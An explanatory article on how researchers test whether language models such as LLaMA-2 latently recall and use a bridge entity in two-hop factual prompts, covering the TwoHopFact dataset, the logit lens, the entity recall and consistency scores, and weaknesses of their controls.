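# Measuring whether language models recall and use the bridge entity in two-hop prompts

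## What would it mean for a model to answer a two-hop prompt in two hops?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. In the process it learns facts, so it can complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Lula". Two-hop prompts test whether a model can combine two such facts when the text does not state the link between them. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" has the same answer, but a person would first work out that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then remember who his mother was. A model that has to produce the next word at once may go through the same two steps within its computation, or it may reach "Lula" another way, and its output would be the same in both cases.

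Researchers call reasoning latent when it happens inside the model, with no intermediate step written out. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to look for latent reasoning and tried it on Meta's LLaMA-2 models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, which is also the source of the "Superstition" example. Whether models reason this way matters partly for correcting them. If a model combines its facts, fixing one of them, such as who sang the song, should also fix the answers that depend on it. If it has stored each combination separately, an editor would have to find and fix every one.

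### Two facts and the entity between them

Yang and colleagues write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. The example needs two:

- (e1, r1, e2) = (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder)
- (e2, r2, e3) = (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula)

They treat each relation as a function that returns a single object, so r1(e1) = e2, and the question becomes r2(r1(e1)), such as mother(singer(Superstition)). This only makes sense when a relation has one object, or one much better known than the rest.

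Stevie Wonder, e2, appears in both triplets and is the *bridge entity*. The prompt refers to him only by a *descriptive mention*, "the singer of 'Superstition'". Completing a *two-hop prompt* like this one depends on two facts joined by a bridge entity. The matching *one-hop prompt* names the bridge entity instead, as in "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The *first hop* is recalling the bridge entity from its descriptive mention. The *second hop* is using the model's information about that entity, which may be false, to complete the prompt.

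A model may not take two steps to answer a prompt that is worded as two hops. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" is chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out) gives the phrase "17th US president" as an example. Writers introduce Andrew Johnson that way so often that the phrase works almost as his name, which makes a question about the 17th president's birthday close to a one-hop question. Determining how many steps the model takes therefore requires evidence from inside the model.

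### The TwoHopFact prompts

To look for such evidence across many kinds of fact, Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 pairs of two-hop and one-hop prompts. The facts come from Wikidata, a free public database. The team chose the relations by hand, preferred entities with many reference links, and wrote one database query for each *fact composition type*, a class of two-hop prompts with the same pair of relations. "Mother of song's singer" is one type, with 533 prompts. The 52 types range in size from 31 prompts, about the spouses of chief executives, to 3,761, about the countries where video game developers have their headquarters.

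Hand-written templates turn the facts into English. One template makes the descriptive mention ("the singer of '…'") and another makes the question ("The mother of … is"). The question template takes either the descriptive mention or the bridge entity's name, so the two prompts in a pair differ in that phrase and nowhere else. Three examples from the dataset:

| Two-hop prompt | Bridge entity | One-hop prompt | Answer |
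|---|---|---|---|
| The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of | Philip K. Dick | Philip K. Dick was born in the city of | Chicago |
| The developer of the game 'Strider' is listed on a stock exchange named | Capcom | Capcom is listed on a stock exchange named | Tokyo Stock Exchange |
| The country with Warsaw as its capital is led by president | Poland | Poland is led by president | Andrzej Duda |

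For facts that change, such as who is president, the team used what was true on January 1, 2022, to suit the period of LLaMA-2's training. They also dropped cases where e1 and e2 are the same, since a model could then "recall" the bridge entity by copying it from the prompt. They describe the bridge entities as unique among the facts of each type, so that no single famous singer or country dominates. This cannot be strictly true, because by the team's own statistics one bridge entity accounts for 15% of the prompts in one type, though that is a modest share for the worst case.

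Some noise remains, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. One prompt reads "The CEO of X was born in the country of", with Parag Agrawal as the bridge entity. Agrawal ran the company on the chosen date, but it was then called Twitter and became X only in July 2023, too late for LLaMA-2 to have learned the new name. A model's failure on this prompt is therefore little evidence about its reasoning.

### Knowing both facts and missing the combination

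Before anyone looked inside models for the two hops, there was a puzzle about their answers. Ofir Press and colleagues, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often got both single facts right and the combined question wrong. The *compositionality gap* is the rate at which this happens:

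gap = (both single facts right, combined answer wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with between one and two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 20 hand-written chains of facts. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, got all 20 first facts and all 20 second facts right but only 12 of the combined questions, a gap of 40%. On reworded versions of the combined questions, it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%. The small number of questions and the size of this change are reasons not to rely on the exact figure.

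Press and colleagues' more striking claim is that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models improved at two-hop questions, but they improved faster at single facts. Suppose a small model gets both facts right for 200 of 1,000 two-hop questions and combines them correctly for 120, while a large model gets both right for 600 and combines them correctly for 360. The large model answers three times as many two-hop questions, but its gap is still 40%, because it fails to combine the facts for 240 of the 600.

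This holds only in part for newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2. The gap shrank less with each step up in size, and for Llama 3 it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The study does not exactly repeat the GPT-3 experiment, because its figures pool four tasks, and only two of them involve encyclopedic facts (the other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling it). The prompts also leave the relations unstated. Each gives ten worked examples and then a bare subject, such as a book title, and the model has to infer what to do with it.

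In the same study, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. This is little evidence about latent reasoning, because a model that can write down the bridge entity doesn't need to hold it internally. But models have also improved at answering immediately. The LessWrong post reports that Gemini 3 Pro, helped by filler text after the question, answered 60% of the post's two-hop questions correctly with no written reasoning, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4.

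### Why the answer does not settle the matter

The gap is a count of answers, so we can't tell from it which hop failed. We also can't assume that the model made both hops when its answer is right. "Superstition" and "Lula" may have appeared together in the training text often enough for the model to store the link directly. Or the model may guess the most common answer to that sort of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) treats both as shortcuts, meaning routes to the answer that do not pass through the bridge entity.

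A model could answer some TwoHopFact prompts correctly with almost no knowledge, by copying a name from the prompt. For example, the answer to "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" is "Somalia". Another prompt requires the founder of the organization led by its chief executive Vasily Levanov, and the answer is Vasily Levanov.

There is also some direct evidence that models reach correct answers in different ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on questions where it got both single facts and their combination right. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym showed up clearly partway through the computation, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director did not show up at all before the year did. Across tasks, the model's accuracy was only weakly related to how visible the intermediate step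 was (r² = 0.22). The director might still have been present in a form their tools missed, but a second readout and interventions on the model gave similar results, which makes that less likely.

Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. The three small models in the 20-chain test often erred by giving the bridge entity itself, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases the model has clearly completed the first hop. A model can also fail after completing the first hop without naming the bridge entity in its output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), summarizing earlier studies of models' internals, notes that a model's higher layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

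A model can complete both hops and still give the wrong answer. Suppose it has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother. If it identifies the singer of "Superstition" as Stevie Wonder and then gives that wrong name, it has met the definition of two hops, but an accuracy test marks it as a failure. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) warns that researchers can be misled both by successes that come from memorised answers and by failures that come from artificial experimental set-ups.

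Yang and colleagues therefore gave up using the answer as the test. They argue that a model's prediction probably combines several routes, from crude word association to something like step-by-step inference, so the two-hop route may be present without deciding the output. They test two narrower things instead. The first is whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder increases when the prompt changes from "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'". They measure this recall with the entity recall score. The second is whether increasing that recall inside the model moves its output towards the output it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. They measure the similarity of the two outputs with the consistency score.

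This avoids the problems of memorised answers and false beliefs. However, a "yes" to both questions shows only that the model has a two-hop route and that this route has an effect in the expected direction. The model may still have reached its answer another way.

### Reading a hidden state

Measuring "internal recall" requires a way to read an entity out of a model partway through its computation. LLaMA-2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update for every token, using that token and the ones before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. The largest version of GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI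 model, has 48 layers, and each of its hidden states has 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. It first rescales the vector (the final normalisation). Then it multiplies the result by the *output matrix*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one raw score per token. These raw scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. In symbols, with x for the hidden state and W for the output matrix:

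probabilities = softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W)

The model does this only with the x that comes out of the last layer. The *logit lens* does it with an x from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, where the middle layers often gave a sensible guess at the next word that later layers then refined. The method needs no extra training because it reuses the model's own output step.

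The output matrix was trained only on the last layer's vector. The usual explanation for why the lens can also work on earlier layers is that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the numbers tend to keep roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next. How far they do so depends on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

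For the "Superstition" prompt, Yang and colleagues apply the lens at the last token of the descriptive mention, where the model has read only "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". Stevie Wonder's name isn't in that text, so if the lens gives his name a higher probability there than after "the singer of 'Thriller'", the model has supplied the association itself.

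## How does the entity recall score measure the first hop?

The entity recall score, or EntRec, is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name. Yang and colleagues define it for a single layer, l:

EntRec at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) · W), at the entry for the name's first token

Here x_l is the hidden state after layer l at the last token of the descriptive mention, and W is the output matrix. For Stevie Wonder and the "Superstition" prompt, the calculation goes like this:

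1. Run the model on the prompt and take the hidden state after layer l at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'".
2. Apply the logit lens to it, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Look up the probability of "Stevie" and take its natural logarithm.

The score is 0 if "Stevie" is certain and becomes more negative as "Stevie" becomes less likely. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so if every token were equally likely, "Stevie" would score about −10.4.

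### The choices in the formula

The model reads from left to right, so the end of the mention is the first position at which it has seen all of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Yang and colleagues had another reason to measure there, because earlier studies had found that the last token of a subject's name often carries much of the model's information about that subject, and that applying the lens to that token in one-hop prompts turns up words related to the subject. EntRec extends this from names to descriptions. If the model works out who the singer is one or two tokens later, at "is" for example, EntRec would miss it. The team expects the real process to be spread over several tokens and layers, and says that the results may be a lower bound for that reason.

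EntRec uses the model's own final normalisation, so at the last layer it equals the log probability that the model assigns to "Stevie" as the next token after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'".

Some models also add a bias to each token's logit, a number that depends on the token but not on the text. The bias tends to be larger for common tokens, so Yang and colleagues leave it out of the formula. Otherwise, a common name could score higher without the model having recalled anyone. This makes no difference for LLaMA-2, whose output step has no bias.

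The score uses only the first token because a language model writes one token at a time. If the model is about to name the singer, "Stevie" should become likely at the end of the mention, but "Wonder" should become likely only after "Stevie". (The first token may be just the opening letters of "Stevie", depending on how the model splits the name.)

### Comparing two prompts

A single EntRec value is hard to interpret. After "the singer of 'Superstition'", the natural next token is a word like "is", so even a name the model has recalled may have a low probability. Names also differ in how common their first tokens are. For example, one bridge entity in TwoHopFact is *The Jungle Book*, and "The" is more likely than "Stevie" almost anywhere in English text.

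Comparing raw scores between models is not much safer. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EntRec to study quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. They compared each layer's scores on TwoHopFact prompts before and after quantizing Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. In Llama3-8B, quantization lowered EntRec in the early layers and raised it considerably in the deeper ones. The compressed model may recall bridge entities better in those deeper layers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization occasionally improves recall. But the score would also rise if compression made all names more likely at that position, including irrelevant ones. Accuracy did not generally improve. Across the three models, quantization reduced first-hop accuracy by as much as 30%, although Llama3-8B was affected least overall.

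Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the model, the layer and the token fixed and changing the prompt. They score "Stevie" once after the true mention and once after a mention that does not describe Stevie Wonder. They make the second mention in two ways:

- *Entity substitution* changes the song, so that "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes "the singer of 'Thriller'". The team picks the new song at random from prompts of the same fact composition type.
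- *Relation substitution* keeps the song and changes the relation, so that "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The team picks the new relation at random from three or four phrases that they wrote for each type of mention.

Entity substitution and relation substitution control for different effects. The word "singer" may make every musician's name more likely, whichever song follows. Entity substitution controls for this because "singer" is in both prompts. The title "Superstition" may make "Stevie" more likely no matter what the prompt says about the song. Relation substitution controls for this because the title is in both prompts.

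The relative frequency is the share of prompts on which the true mention scores higher than the substitute. The team treats 0.5 as chance.

Here is how the count works for four songs from the dataset under entity substitution. The log probabilities are invented.

| Song in the true mention | Bridge entity | Score after the true mention | Score after another song | Change | Counted as a rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
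| Superstition | Stevie Wonder | −7.20 | −11.90 | +4.70 | Yes |
| I Wanna Be Down | Brandy | −9.80 | −10.30 | +0.50 | Yes |
| Rêver | Mylène Farmer | −10.41 | −10.42 | +0.01 | Yes |
| Let's Get It In | Lloyd | −9.10 | −8.90 | −0.20 | No |

The score rises for three songs out of four, so the relative frequency is 0.75. For "Superstition", the true mention makes "Stevie", the first token of the singer's name, about 110 times more likely, though its probability is still only about 1 in 1,300. For "Rêver", the first token of the singer's name becomes only 1% more likely, but both rises count equally toward the relative frequency.

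The relative frequency measures how often the entity recall score rises, but not how far. A model could therefore get a perfect 1.0 from tiny rises on every prompt, while a model with very large rises on 70% of prompts would get 0.7 or a little more. This measure has some merit because log probabilities vary a lot between tokens and layers, and a few very large changes could dominate an average.

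### What LLaMA-2 7B did

The smallest model in the experiment, LLaMA-2 7B, has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. With entity substitution, the relative frequency grew with depth and peaked at 0.71 in layer 31. With relation substitution, it was noisier and peaked at 0.63 in layer 20. Both peaks were higher in the 13B and 70B versions.

Chance can't explain these frequencies, since with 45,595 prompts it would typically move them by only about 0.002. But 0.71 doesn't mean that the model made the first hop on 71% of the prompts, because the score would rise on about half of them with no recall at all. If recalling the entity always raises the score, and the score is otherwise equally likely to rise or fall, then a frequency of 0.71 corresponds to recall on 42% of the prompts (0.42 + 0.58 ÷ 2 = 0.71), and 0.63 corresponds to recall on 26%. Either estimate could easily be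 well off, as the real process is surely less simple, but they give a better sense of the size of the effect than the raw frequencies do.

The team also did not restrict the count to prompts where the model knows the first fact. One prompt describes its bridge entity as the spouse of Vladimir Pyshnenko, and a 7-billion-parameter model may never have learned who that is. The gap between 0.71 and 1 therefore includes both facts the model doesn't know and facts it knows but fails to recall.

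The layer at which the score peaks also matters. Layer 31 is the last layer, where EntRec is simply the model's prediction of the next token. The best-known number, 0.71, is thus the share of prompts on which the true mention makes the bridge entity's first token more likely to be predicted next. It does not measure an intermediate step that the model could have used, because later tokens in the prompt can only draw on earlier layers' hidden states for this position. Recall that first appears in layer 31 therefore comes too late to help with the second hop. Yang and colleagues also describe increased recall across the later layers, so the finding does not rest on layer 31 alone. The relation substitution peak is at layer 20, early enough for later tokens to draw on.

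The averages combine fact composition types with very different results. In the 7B model, 18 of the 52 types peaked above 0.8 with entity substitution, and 21 did with relation substitution. One type that did so with both is "president of anthem's country", which has prompts such as "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president". It peaked at 0.97 with entity substitution (37 of its 38 prompts) and 0.87 with relation substitution (33 of 38). Taking the highest frequency across 32 layers inflates the results for small types like this one, because their frequencies vary more by chance, but chance would not produce 37 out of 38.

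A more likely reason for the high figure is that the country is easy to identify from an anthem's title. The title in the example contains the country's name, Artsakh, and many anthem titles are in a language that narrows the choice to one or two countries. A model could often identify the country without having learned which anthem belongs to it. This still fits the definition of the first hop, but it requires much less knowledge than naming the singer of an obscure song.

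### The appositive check

The substitution tests are informative only if EntRec is related to recall. Yang and colleagues check this with appositives. An appositive is a noun phrase that follows another and identifies the same thing, like the name in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". If the prompt stops at the comma, the singer's name is a natural continuation.

The team takes the hidden state at the end of the mention, at one layer, and considers a very small shift in the direction that raises EntRec fastest. They then calculate whether this shift would make "Stevie" more or less likely as the next token after the comma. They repeat this for every layer and measure the share of prompts on which "Stevie" becomes more likely. This share is above chance in most of the middle and late layers, which the team calls indirect evidence that EntRec is a reasonable proxy for recall.

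EntRec concerns the token immediately after the mention, but the name in this test comes one place later, after the comma. The shift can affect the name only if later layers carry it from one token to another, so the result isn't true by definition. It shows that the direction EntRec identifies influences what the model writes next.

The check covers only the 7B model. It also leaves out mentions that end in certain punctuation, such as titles with a question mark or exclamation mark, because adding a comma there changes how LLaMA-2 splits the text into tokens. Like the substitution tests, it considers only the direction of a change, not its size.

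A more basic limit is that the check tests a word, not the knowledge behind it. If the team had used the direction for "Michael", "Michael" would probably have become more likely after the comma, even though no Michael sang "Superstition". The check supports the claim that EntRec measures something that affects which name the model writes. Only the substitution tests address whether the model favours "Stevie" because it has identified the singer, so the quality of their controls matters a lot.

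### Problems with the relation substitutes

Entity substitution is a fairly clean control. The two prompts have the same wording apart from the song, and the other song is a random choice, so a model that knew nothing about songs would come out close to 0.5. Relation substitution is messier, as some of the team's phrases show:

| True mention | One of its substitutes |
|---|---|
| the spouse of Hiromi Suzuki | the father of Hiromi Suzuki |
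| the developer of the game 'Strider' | a plagiarist of 'Strider' |
| the country with Warsaw as its capital | the country which does not have Warsaw as its capital |
| John Tien's undergrad university | the university where John Tien was not admitted |
| the movie featuring Dominick Cobb as the main character | the movie where Dominick Cobb is not the antagonist |

The first of these works well because "father" is as natural as "spouse" and refers to a different person. Mentions of someone's spouse make up about 12% of the dataset, and their substitutes are all ordinary family relations.

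Many of the others are negations. Of the 75 phrases on the team's list, 23 contain "not" or "never". If each phrase was equally likely to be chosen, about one prompt in six got one of these. A model that reads "the country which does not have Warsaw as its capital" may well recall Poland despite the negation. The true mention then has little room to score higher, so the test would underestimate the first hop.

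The Dominick Cobb phrase is a mistake. Cobb is the hero of *Inception*, so the substitute, a movie where he is not the antagonist, is as true of the bridge entity as the original phrase.

Other differences can raise the result. The team reads EntRec at the last token of the mention, and relation substitution often changes that token. "John Tien's undergrad university" ends in "university", while its substitute ends in "admitted". Names follow some words more readily than others, so the two scores can differ because of grammar. They can also differ because of the relation's meaning, since "the singer of" makes musicians' names likelier than "a plagiarist of" does, even if the model has never encountered the song. Under relation substitution, a model without knowledge might therefore get 0.4 on one type and 0.8 on another, rather than 0.5 on each. The 7B results are compatible with this, since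 relation substitution had the lower overall peak but put more types above 0.8.

A model could even pass both tests without connecting the song to the relation. Suppose that "singer" makes all musicians' names slightly more likely and that "Superstition" makes "Stevie" more likely by association. The true mention contains both words, so it scores higher than "the singer of 'Thriller'", which lacks "Superstition", and "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", which lacks "singer". This could be called a crude form of recall, but the same model would also favour Stevie Wonder after "a singer who hates 'Superstition'", which describes somebody else.

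To find out how much of the effect comes from wording, one could count how often changing "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" raises the score of an unrelated singer, such as Michael Jackson. If the change raised the score of "Michael" about as often as that of "Stevie", the relation test would be no evidence of recall. Yang and colleagues report no such control. They note that the results of relation substitution are noisier, but do not discuss the negations or the changes in wording.

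### Names that start the same way

Many entities share a first token, and EntRec does not distinguish between them. If a model wrongly attributed "Superstition" to Stevie Nicks, "Stevie" would still become more likely, and the test would count this as recall of Stevie Wonder.

Such mix-ups are probably rare among singers but more common among institutions and countries. The bridge entities in TwoHopFact include the University of Mumbai, the University of Birmingham, the United States Military Academy and the Republic of Artsakh, for which the score depends on "University", "United" or "Republic". In the anthem example above, a rise in EntRec therefore means that "Republic" became more likely, and many countries' official names begin with that word. The problem is worse for *The Jungle Book*, because its score is the log probability of "The" after "The novel with 'Shere Khan' as the main character",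 which has almost nothing to do with whether the model has recalled the book.

Entity substitution mostly fails to detect recall when the two entities' names start with the same token. Suppose the true mention is "the university founded by Joseph Chamberlain" (University of Birmingham) and the substitute is "the university founded by John Wilson" (University of Mumbai). A model that recalls both universities perfectly will make "University" more likely in both cases, so either score is about equally likely to be higher. This pulls the relative frequency towards 0.5, and the 0.71 may therefore be too low.

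With relation substitution, shared tokens can also make a model appear to recall the entity when it hasn't. If the true mention suggests a university name more strongly than the substitute does, "University" becomes more likely even if the model hasn't identified the university. The risk is small for universities described by their founder, because the substitutes include phrases like "the alma mater of", which suggest a university just as strongly. The risk is greater for the 4,748 prompts, about a tenth of the dataset, that describe a university by someone who attended it, because their substitutes end in words such as "rejected" and "admitted".

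Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the first token makes EntRec an approximation. They argue that this matches how a language model works, since the model has to prepare the next token and not the whole name. That is a good reason to score "Stevie" instead of "Wonder", but it doesn't help when two candidates begin with the same token, as the University of Mumbai and the University of Birmingham do. Researchers could easily fix part of the problem with the existing data by counting only the prompts where the true and substitute bridge entities start with different tokens. Distinguishing entities that share a first token requires a readout that covers the whole name, and later researchers have built some.

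## How does the consistency score measure the second hop?

A model could recall Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and then make no use of him. To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues therefore compare the model's outputs for the two-hop and one-hop prompts. The consistency score, or CnstScore, measures how alike they are:

CnstScore = −0.5 · H(p2H, p1H) − 0.5 · H(p1H, p2H)

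Here p2H is the list of probabilities that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary as the next token after the two-hop prompt, and p1H is the same list for the one-hop prompt. H is the *cross-entropy*, which the team defines as:

H(Q, P) = −Σ P_i log Q_i

The cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithm of each token's probability in Q, weighted by the token's probability in P. It is small when the tokens that are likely under P are also likely under Q. (Many textbooks write Q and P in the opposite order, but CnstScore uses both orders, so this doesn't affect the score.) Because of the minus signs in CnstScore, a higher score means the distributions are more similar, and no score can be above 0.

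For an example with invented numbers, suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Mary" and "Lula", and that the model has learned the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother. After the one-hop prompt it gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 and "Lula" 0.3. After the two-hop prompt it gives "Mary" 0.2 and "Lula" 0.8, perhaps because "Superstition" and "Lula" often appeared together in its training text. Then:

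- H(p2H, p1H) = −(0.7 × ln 0.2 + 0.3 × ln 0.8) ≈ 1.194
- H(p1H, p2H) = −(0.2 × ln 0.7 + 0.8 × ln 0.3) ≈ 1.035
- CnstScore ≈ −0.5 × 1.194 − 0.5 × 1.035 ≈ −1.114

If the probability of "Mary" after the two-hop prompt then rises to 0.3, the outputs become more alike and CnstScore rises to about −0.950.

LLaMA-2's output covers its whole vocabulary, but only for the next position, so CnstScore compares how the two answers begin. The prompt's wording therefore matters, because after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", a model might well continue with "a", as in "a singer". The mother prompts in TwoHopFact end in "is named", so the natural next word is a name.

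### Why the score ignores the correct answer

In the example, CnstScore rises as the model moves away from the correct answer. This is intended, since a model can make the second hop using false information. A test based on the probability of "Lula" would count the change as a failure.

CnstScore also doesn't require anyone to decide which answers count as correct, because it uses only the model's own answer to the one-hop prompt as its reference. TwoHopFact, for example, lists "United States of America" as the birth country of the singer Lloyd, but a model might reasonably begin its answer with "America" or "the".

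Checking only whether the two prompts produce the same word would miss most small changes in probability, though it wouldn't require a correct answer either. When "Mary" rises from 0.2 to 0.3, "Lula" is still the more likely name, so the model's written answer stays the same.

The disadvantage of using the whole output is that tokens unrelated to the answer also affect the score. CnstScore can rise because the probability of "the" or of an opening quotation mark becomes more similar across the two prompts. These changes would matter most when the model has no clear answer and spreads its probability over many tokens.

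### Pushing up the recall score

The model could give similar outputs without making the second hop if it had memorised both answers. Yang and colleagues therefore test whether recalling Stevie Wonder makes the outputs more alike, by changing the recall and measuring the effect on the outputs.

They can't change EntRec directly, because it is a number they calculate from the hidden state and the model itself never uses it. They can change the hidden state, though, and both scores depend on that. The test for one prompt and one layer works as follows:

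1. Run the one-hop prompt and save its output, p1H. This stays fixed throughout.
2. Run the two-hop prompt and take the hidden state x after layer l, at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'".
3. Calculate the gradient of EntRec at x. This is the direction in which a small change to x raises the log probability of "Stevie" fastest.
4. Move x along that direction by an amount α, which gives x + α · ∇EntRec(x).
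5. Put the new vector in place of x and let the rest of the model run. Replacing a hidden state during a run in this way is *activation patching*. It gives a new p2H, and so a new CnstScore.
6. Find the slope of CnstScore at α = 0, that is, how fast it starts to change as α grows from zero.

A prompt counts as a case of the second hop if its slope is positive. The result is the share of prompts with a positive slope, which is another relative frequency with a chance level of 0.5.

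The slope also has a simple geometrical meaning. By the chain rule of calculus, it equals the dot product of two gradients:

slope = ∇EntRec(x) · ∇CnstScore(x)

One gradient points in the direction that raises recall of "Stevie" fastest, and the other in the direction that raises consistency fastest. The slope is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Each hidden state in LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. An angle of 89.9 degrees would count as the second hop, but 90.1 degrees would not.

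The test doesn't work at the last layer because a change there can't affect later tokens. The team therefore sets that layer's result to 0.5 by hand.

### What a positive slope can show

The test is causal because the team changes the hidden state while keeping the prompt the same. If the slope is positive, the layers above carry some effect of the change from the end of the mention to the end of the prompt, and that effect makes the two outputs more alike. A correlation between high EntRec and high CnstScore would be much weaker evidence, because both scores could be higher for a well-known singer without either affecting the other.

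However, the slope describes only the start of the change. Suppose that on some prompt CnstScore depends on α like this:

CnstScore(α) = −2 + 0.1α − α²

The slope at zero is 0.1, so the prompt counts as a case of the second hop. But the score rises only from −2 to −1.9975, then returns to −2 when α reaches 0.1 and falls to −2.9 when α reaches 1. Any change large enough to matter would therefore make the outputs less alike.

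*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by making a larger change, replacing the whole hidden state. It takes the layer-5 hidden state for a bridge entity from one fact and puts it into a two-hop question that describes the same entity through another fact. With Stevie Wonder, this might mean using the hidden state from "the singer of 'Isn't She Lovely'" in the prompt about "Superstition". If the answer stays the same, the later layers can work with either version. The paper concludes that models learn to handle new two-hop questions as their representations of an entity gradually become alike across contexts. This experiment tests whether two versions of Stevie Wonder are interchangeable, so it can't replace the gradient test, which tests whether more of "Stevie" helps. But the hidden state it inserts is one the model actually produces, and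 the change is big enough to alter an answer.

A positive slope also doesn't show that the model looked up Stevie Wonder's mother. The one-hop prompt contains his name, which will make words associated with him more likely, whatever the question is. Pushing the two-hop prompt towards "Stevie" may make some of the same words more likely, which would raise CnstScore even if the model never looked up his mother.

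Common answers cause a similar problem. For "The singer of 'Let's Get It In' was born in the country of", a push towards almost any American-sounding name could make "United" more likely. This would bring the output closer to the one-hop answer for Lloyd even if the model had no information about his birthplace.

The test can also miss the second hop. If the model has already recalled Stevie Wonder and used what it knows about his mother, a further push can't improve the consistency score much, and the sign of the slope may depend on side effects. So a model that made both hops perfectly on every prompt wouldn't necessarily get a relative frequency near 1.

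The gradient of EntRec may not be the right direction to push. Following it is the fastest way to make the logit lens show "Stevie", but the model may represent Stevie Wonder differently.

### What LLaMA-2 7B did

In LLaMA-2 7B, the share of prompts with a positive slope was above 0.5 in the middle and late layers, by more than chance would explain, and peaked at 0.64 in layer 30. Yang and colleagues call this moderate evidence of the second hop. The larger models they tested did not do clearly better.

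By the same rough calculation as for the first hop, 0.64 corresponds to use of the entity on 28% of the prompts, compared with 42% for recall under entity substitution. This estimate is less reliable than the one for the first hop, because a model that already uses the entity fully may not have a positive slope.

The position of the peak is a reason for caution. Layer 30 is the second-to-last layer and the last at which the change can have any effect. For a real second hop, layer 31 would have to bring the information from the mention to the end of the prompt and turn it into the name of Stevie Wonder's mother. This is possible, since the hidden state for "the singer of 'Superstition'" may already hold some information about his family, but a direct effect on a few related words seems at least as likely. The middle layers leave more room for a second hop, so their results are better evidence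 for one, although their frequencies are below 0.64.

The team also ran the test on an untrained version of LLaMA-2 7B with random parameters. Its frequencies were about 0.5, as they should be if the method has no built-in tendency towards positive slopes. This control can't rule out the word associations described above, because an untrained model has none. A stricter control would push the trained model towards an unrelated singer and count how often its output still became more like the one-hop output for Stevie Wonder.

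The results vary a lot between fact composition types, as they did for the first hop. Ten of the 52 types peaked above 0.8 in the 7B model. "President of anthem's country" reached 0.84, or 32 of its 38 prompts. "Founder of person's undergraduate university" reached 0.86 across 1,122 prompts, too many for chance to explain the result.

The university result is still hard to interpret, because EntRec uses only the first token of a name. One prompt of this type is about the founder of John Tien's university, the United States Military Academy, and the listed answer is Thomas Jefferson. The test pushes the hidden state towards "United", which could make famous Americans, including Jefferson, more likely answers even if the model has no information about who founded the academy.

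### Giving the model the facts

Yang and colleagues check CnstScore itself by adding facts to the prompt. They compare the output for the one-hop prompt with the outputs for several other prompts, using LLaMA-2 7B. The prompts are of three kinds:

| Text before "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" | What the model still has to supply | Average CnstScore |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The singer and his mother | Lowest |
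| The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder. | His mother | Highest |
| The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder. The mother of Stevie Wonder is named Lula. | Nothing | In between |

The team predicted that the score would be higher when the text names only the singer than when it also gives the answer. With only the singer's name, the model has to use what it has learned about his mother, as it does for the one-hop prompt. If the text also contains "Lula", the model can copy the name instead. The average scores matched this prediction, which the team takes as indirect evidence that CnstScore reflects use of the model's own knowledge.

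In the two-token example, the model's own answer is "Mary", with a probability of 0.7. If the text contains the correct answer, "Lula", and the model copies it with a probability of 0.99, CnstScore falls to about −2.21. Two identical outputs would score −0.611. The correct answer therefore scores much worse than the model's own answer, as it should in a measure of the second hop.

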